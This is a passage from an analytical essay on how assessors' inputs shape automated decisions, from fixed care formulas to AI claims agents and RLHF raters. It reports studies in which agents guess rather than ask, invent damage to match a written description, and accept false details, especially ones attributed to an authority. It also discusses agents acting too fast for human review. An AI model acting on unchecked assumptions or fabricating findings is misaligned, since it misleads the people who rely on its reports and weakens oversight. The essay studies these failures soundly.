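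An appeal against a fixed rule can easily become a challenge to the person who entered the data. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for clients, advises them to show what care they would go without, but also to search an 18-page report for answers that the nurse got wrong. If a hearing officer can't change the hours attached to a tier, the nurse's answers are the obvious thing to challenge. The guide also says that the director of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they didn't understand the algorithm, so it would be unfair to expect a nurse to know that one point on one item would reduce a client's care by dozens of hours.

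Assessors do control the facts they record, and arguably should answer for them. In Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*, a Nebraska mother says that more than half of the answers about her two sons were wrong. The form described them as able to eat and use the bathroom with minimal supervision, when both needed constant help. If she is right, somebody recorded the facts badly, and the formula did not cause the error. But she also says that she was away having cancer treatment and the department refused to reschedule, so the assessor spoke to hired caregivers instead. Part of the fault would then lie with whoever set the timetable.

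Elish's argument fits these hearings better than it fits the lawsuits. The plaintiffs in Arkansas and Idaho sued the agencies or their heads, and the courts' orders bound those defendants, not the nurses. In 2021, a federal judge also let a case against leaders of the Arkansas department proceed, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Suit over care cuts proceeds, judge says*. State lawyers denied any deliberate wrongdoing.

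Running a case again with accurate answers can often show whether the entry or the rule was at fault, as with the Australian man with poor sight, though a rushed visit or poor training may have caused a wrong entry. Fries did something similar for Ethel Jacobs when he worked out her category from the answers on file and showed that the error was in the software and not the nurse's work. But he had invented the algorithm, and Bessey's guardian had no such expert and, by her account, no formula to run.

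## AI agents that act on information people collect

The council's formula does not account for the fire in the applicant's kitchen. An AI agent built on a language model, however, could read the assessor's note about the fire, ask whether anything similar has happened before, compare the answer with a doctor's letter and then book a carer.

When an AI agent uses an assessor's comments as input, the assessor can affect the result with any sentence, not just by changing a score from 2 to 3. This effect is harder to predict because sentences have no published weights. Like a human superior, the agent can also treat a report as unreliable or request evidence. But because it acts on its own conclusion, people may have less time to catch a mistake.

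### One insurance claim, step by step

Insurers already use agents for simple claims. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Seven agents split the work of checking the customer's cover, looking for a matching storm in the weather records, looking for signs of fraud and calculating the payment. The last agent writes a summary for an employee, who decides whether to pay. The agents finish their work in less than five minutes.

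Nemo's customers report their own losses. Suppose instead that an insurer sends a field worker to the house and lets a single AI agent pay the claim. The worker photographs the freezer and the kitchen floor, and writes, "Power off 20 hours. All food spoiled. Boards lifting from storm water." The agent reads the policy, compares the report with other records, asks any follow-up questions, and pays A$450 for the food and A$2,600 for the floor.

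| What goes wrong | Kind of input | Who could stop the payment |
|---|---|---|
| The worker copies "20 hours" from the customer's form, but the power was off for 6 | Careless | The agent, if it checks the grid company's records |
| The worker doesn't mention that the boards were rotten before the storm | Missing | The agent, if it asks about the floor's earlier condition |
| The worker wants to help the owner and sends a picture of another floor | False | Someone who visits the house, or a check on where the picture came from |
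| The agent reports lifted boards that the picture doesn't show | The agent's own error | A claims handler who looks at the picture and not only at the summary |

A fixed rule that paid for any outage longer than 12 hours would accept the 20-hour figure, but an agent with access to the grid company's records could find the mistake in seconds. The floor is harder to check, because there may be no record of its condition before the storm.

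A claims handler could stop the payment only if the handler saw the claim. The Nemo article says that "payout decisions are never automated". Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, from March 2026, says the system passes potential rejections to experienced handlers, but doesn't say whether a person still approves every payment. If handlers saw only the rejections, they could protect honest customers from a wrong refusal, but nobody would check a false claim that the agents had accepted. An insurer might reasonably take that risk for a few hundred dollars of food. Allianz processed 49.7% of its pet insurance claims in Germany fully automatically in 2025.

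The company also compares the AI's outputs with how claims turn out. This should reveal whether the model pays too little or too much on average, but probably not the wrong floor, because the recorded outcome would be an ordinary payment.

### What a photograph proves

A photograph used to be harder to fake than a note. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of the sort people submit in disputes, including spoiled food and damaged cars, and had six image generators each produce a matching fake. They showed images from this collection to 136 members of the public and four AI models. People were right 64.8% of the time overall, but did no better than chance on the two strongest generators. The AI models never mistook a real photograph for a fake, but they caught an average of only 5.9% of the fakes from one of those two generators.

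The four models tended to make the same mistakes, while people made different ones, so an insurer would gain little by having a second model check a suspicious picture. A person might help more, but someone whose accuracy is close to chance will also reject many real photographs. The models tested are about a year old, and newer ones may be better at spotting fakes, although image generators have also improved.

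Even when the picture is real, an agent may base its report on the written description that comes with it instead. *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment* (2026) describes an agent that writes reports on damaged cars. When the model had only the driver's description of the accident, it invented damage to match. When it had only the photographs, it detected that a car was damaged but not where, and 78% of its reports described damage that didn't exist or put it in the wrong place. The reports became much more accurate when a separate program first marked the damaged area.

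In the storm claim, an agent that has read "boards lifting" might therefore report lifted boards in a photo of a wet floor. The claims handler would then have a note and a photo report that agree only because both are based on the same sentence from the field worker.

### Do agents ask for what is missing?

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can get the facts they need from people. They wrote 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or scheduling staff, and left some facts out of the agent's request and records. Only an "operator" knew these facts. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. Its records list 11:40 as the deadline for vehicle 1 to return, but the operator knows that today's deadline is 10:00.

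Tang and colleagues also calculated how much each missing fact was worth. An unworkable plan has a loss of 1. A workable plan's loss is its extra cost as a share of the lowest possible cost, capped at 1. Suppose the agent has two sensible routes. One is 100 km long but gets vehicle 1 back after 10:00, and the other is 135 km long and gets it back in time. If the agent picks the short route without asking, it risks a loss of 1. If it picks the long route, it wastes at most 35 km, a loss of 0.35. So 0.35 is the smallest worst-case loss the agent can guarantee without asking, and they use this as the value of the fact.

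In the actual task the value was 0.353, but it fell to 0.007 for an agent that already knew all the other missing facts. The importance of a missing fact, like that of a pivotal input, depends on the other answers. For comparison, the tasks also included facts that sounded just as important but didn't change the best plan, such as an earlier return time for vehicle 2.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable when the agent had to ask | Average loss when the agent had to ask | Average loss when told everything |
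|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

When the agents had all the facts at the start, only 5–28% of their plans were unworkable, so most of the failures came from the agents not learning facts they needed rather than from poor planning. The models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't, which is only slightly better than asking at random. Asking more questions didn't always help. On one set of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

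The rules allowed the operator to answer only questions about a specific vehicle, person or place, so an agent that asked "Is there anything else I should know?" learned nothing. This made it harder to get information by asking than it is in most offices, where a helpful field worker would probably mention the rotten boards in response to that question.

In the main tests, software played the operator, but Tang and colleagues also had 19 people do it, in 79 sessions with the DeepSeek model on 22 of the tasks. Each person could reject up to two plans. This helped a lot, as about 33% of the first plans were unworkable, compared with 8% of the final ones. However, these people had the missing facts in front of them and a program that showed them whether each plan would work, while a claims handler who has never seen the house has neither the facts nor such a program.

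People were also less helpful than the usual simulated user, an ordinary language model playing the operator. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the model's. Developers who test agents only on simulated users may therefore overestimate how much real users will help.

### Guessing instead of asking

An agent that doesn't ask may still guess correctly. In *EA-Bench*, Xu, Wan and Zhao (2026) gave nine models office tasks in which some information was missing, contradictory or buried among irrelevant files. On the easier tasks, accuracy was 5.3 to 24.5 percentage points lower than with complete instructions, depending on the model. Of the successes on these tasks, 22.7% relied on something the model had assumed without checking. A supervisor who looked only at the results would count these as good work, as with the council's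 unchecked answers on meals.

OpenAI's Astra asked for more information than the other eight models. On the easier tasks, at the mildest level of missing information, it asked for an average of one fact per attempt, while the others asked for 0.2 to 0.6. When the instructions contradicted each other, Astra again asked for one fact and the others for 0.3 to 0.7. Astra also had the highest overall score. On the harder tasks, the other eight models asked for nothing, even when the instructions were contradictory. Some of them couldn't do these tasks even with complete instructions, so asking better questions would not have been enough.

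*PersonaCUABench* (2026) found a similar gap among agents that operate a computer for someone. When the task was to find information, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases (23.0% and 11.8%). Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 53% were about something the user had already said, and only 24% were about something the user had left out.

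When the task was to take an action, how often agents asked a question depended heavily on the user's instructions. They asked in 78% of cases when the user had wanted to review the action first, but in only 16% when the user had told them to go ahead. Most of the questions in the first group were requests for confirmation. A request for confirmation lets the user stop the action, but it won't reveal a fact that neither the user nor the agent has thought of.

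Agents may even act without knowing their task. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" and let the models either act or ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol, an older model, took an ordinary action in 94.6% of its responses in a simulated online shop and in 36.7% in a simulated science lab. It could still see its earlier actions, which sometimes hinted at the goal, so some of these responses may have been sensible guesses.

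Ordinary chatbots also rarely ask for missing information. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial AI assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. The models it tested asked for clarification in fewer than 11% of those cases, and the larger ones were not clearly better. This matters less in a chat, where the user can read the answer and add what was missing, than when an agent pays a claim straight away.

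One remedy is to plan the questions in advance. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that took people through set steps before a doctor's appointment, starting with their clinical background. The study randomly assigned 802 American adults to groups, and the results matched patients' health context in 98.9% of cases with the structured agent, compared with 90.4% in a comparison group. Google built the agent and ran the study, and a wrong answer had limited consequences because the agent only helped people prepare. But an insurer that no longer decides claims by formula could still use its old form as a list of questions, requiring its agent to ask about the age and earlier condition of every damaged floor before following up freely.

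### What models do with a false detail

The agent also has to notice when a report is wrong. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 medical cases that each contained one invented detail, such as a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" or a "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*). After doctors checked the cases, Omar and colleagues counted how often six models elaborated on the false detail.

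This happened in 50–82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A warning in the prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six models, from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to give their most predictable answer made no significant difference.

These models are now old, so the percentages are little help in estimating how often a current agent would make the same mistake. The harm also depends on what the model does next. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that a made-up reference and a made-up treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do very different things. A model that explains what serum neurostatin measures has made an error, which could hurt someone if the model then orders a drug because of it.

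A real assessor would also be unlikely to invent a blood test. The German transplant centres falsely reported dialysis, a real treatment that many of their patients needed. A well-informed model can recognise that "serum neurostatin" isn't a real test, but it can't determine whether a particular patient had dialysis on Tuesday without the treatment log or the bill. So the experiment tests agents on falsehoods that should become easier to detect as models improve, while plausible lies may remain just as hard to detect.

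A larger 2026 study by Omar and colleagues used material closer to ordinary records. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, they tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, some of which contained real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added. Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, said that "what matters is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written". *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models were generally harder to mislead, with some exceptions, and that models were more likely to accept a false claim if the text attributed it to an authority.

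A field worker might learn to game an agent after noticing that claims go through more easily if the note says "a surveyor confirmed this". A phrase that persuades one human claims handler may annoy the next, but if one agent handles every claim, the same phrase could work thousands of times.

### Agents that hire people to collect facts

Some agents can also find their own assessors. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets software post paid tasks for people to do, such as taking a photograph or making a phone call. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers.

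RentAHuman had little work for people. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 had been posted through channels meant for software. People can use those channels too, so this doesn't prove that an AI agent wrote the listings, but some accounts posted a task every minute or less. By the researchers' count, workers had filled 0.8% of the available places. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled. One of the researchers did a small task and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. A reporter who tried the site for two days had no more success (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

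Some of the tasks closely resembled an assessor's job. A system called GroundAssist posted seven listings asking workers to phone an organisation and send its answers in a set format to a web address, where software would collect them, apparently without anyone reading them first. The workers supplied inputs without any way of knowing what decision they would affect, much like Rotterdam's caseworkers when they commented on a client's attitude. They also couldn't tell who had hired them. The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through the software channels.

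RentAHuman was still small by the end of May. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 779 listings for actual tasks, almost all on RentAHuman. Only 72 labeled the poster as an agent or a bot, and these came from 20 display names. The posters had cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks. Two rival sites had one listing in total.

On its page at the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company says it collects data for AI and robotics companies and takes part in an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat, but it doesn't say how many jobs people have completed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, cautions that others need to repeat the early RentAHuman measurements on more platforms and over a longer period. For now, there is good evidence that software can post such tasks and that people apply for them, but little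 evidence that agents regularly get facts this way.

If the practice grows, pay could give workers a reason to fake their results, which is a familiar problem. Workers usually have to prove that they did the task. YeckehZaare found that 37.1% of listings asked for a photograph, 30.9% for proof of identity and 10.7% for proof of location. A worker who gets $10 for a picture of a shop shelf could earn the same by sending an old or computer-generated picture, without travelling to the shop. Stricter proof makes cheating harder but requires workers to reveal more about themselves to an unknown client. An agent could instead hire two workers who don't know each other and compare their answers. This would catch many careless mistakes, though both workers might copy the same photograph from the shop's website.

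It is also unclear who has to step in when such a task goes wrong. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that an AI agent has no legal identity, so the worker's contract must be with the developer, the account's owner or the platform, and that the law hasn't settled which. A worker who becomes suspicious can refuse the job, but the agent can offer it to someone else.

### Raters who help to train a model

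People also supply the data that shape a model's behaviour before anyone uses it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The rater is an assessor too, with each preference as an input, the training method as the rule, and the developer as the rule-setter. But a rating slightly changes how the model responds to everyone, rather than deciding one person's case.

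A rater who cares about the result might exaggerate. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two raters and two possible behaviours. Suppose Ana cares only about clear explanations and Ben cares only about sources. A balanced answer scores 0.5 for both clarity and sources, so it is worth 0.5 to each rater and 1 in total. A very clear answer without sources scores 0.75 for clarity and 0 for sources, so it is worth 0.75 to Ana and nothing to Ben. If both raters are honest, the model learns to give the balanced answer.

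Now suppose Ana pretends that she dislikes sources as much as she likes clarity. Her reported value for the balanced answer is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which lowers that answer's total to 0.5. The answer without sources still totals 0.75, so the model learns to give that one. Ana gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and Ben gets nothing.

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that two recent methods for combining people's preferences aren't strategyproof, and that in the worst case a single strategic rater can make one of them almost useless to the group.

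They also proved that a strategyproof method, one in which no rater can gain by being dishonest, can leave the group much worse off. Their argument builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Roughly, if nobody can gain by voting dishonestly, the voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter can be terrible for everyone else, and the two options may both be bad. With *k* raters, a strategyproof method may therefore give the group only 1/*k* of the benefit it could have had, or a tenth with ten raters.

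One compromise is to use the median of the raters' preferences. Suppose three raters give sources a weight of 0, 1 and 1. The average is 0.67 and the median is 1. If the first rater claims a weight of −10, the average drops to −2.67, but the median is still 1. The method has to estimate these weights from a limited number of comparisons, so a rater may still gain a little by lying. Collecting four times as many comparisons from that rater cuts the upper limit on this gain by about half. To be cautious, the method chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

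The median ignores how strongly people feel. If 51 raters don't care about sources and 49 care a great deal, the median weight is 0 and the model isn't rewarded for giving any. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that their method approaches the best result for the group as raters and comparisons increase, but this depends on the median being close to the average, which it isn't in this example. They also assume that the developer can adjust each quality of the model's answers separately. In practice, making answers shorter may also make them less complete.

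This work is theoretical and doesn't show how often raters misreport. Many probably have no reason to. A rater who is paid per comparison and never uses the model gains nothing from changing its behaviour, but earns more per hour by clicking quickly. If most hurried raters pick the longer answer, the median will favour long answers too. A developer can check for carelessness by including some pairs in which one answer is clearly wrong. This check won't catch someone like Ana, who would answer those correctly and exaggerate only when the choice is a matter of taste.

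### What carries over from fixed rules

The incentive to distort an input comes from the assessor's situation, so it should remain when an agent replaces a formula. A loan officer who earns a fee for every loan has the same reason to leave out a debt whether a formula or an agent reads the file. An agent may make lying harder because it can ask follow-up questions, and the answers must all be consistent. But the assessor who lied also answers those questions, so they should work well against careless entries and less well against a determined liar, unless the agent can also consult a source that the assessor doesn't control.

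AI agents also raise the problem of who can stop a decision, and their speed makes it worse. A supervisor with 200 files a day has at least that day to step in. If an agent pays a claim within minutes of receiving the note, a person can prevent a mistake only if the system waits for approval. Otherwise, someone has to reverse the mistake afterwards. An insurer may be able to recover a payment for spoiled food, but it is much harder to restore someone's care if the agent has cancelled it and the carer has taken another job.

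Bunching may not occur when an agent weighs a whole file, because there is no visible cut-off. The records may then have no spike to reveal that someone is slanting reports. A spike could still appear at any fixed limit in the process around the agent. For instance, if claims under A$500 go through faster, we'd expect many claims for A$490.

An AI agent may also lack the consistency that is a large part of the Australian government's case for a fixed rule. It might pay one customer and refuse another because two field workers described the same kind of damage in different words.

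However, an agency can investigate this more easily with an agent than with a human official, who would remember the first version of a file. The agency can copy the file, change one sentence and run the agent again, several times if the results vary. By doing this with a few hundred old claims, an insurer could find out which statements change the decision and whether a phrase such as "a surveyor confirmed this" affects the payment. It would still have to send someone to look at the floor to find out whether the statement was true.
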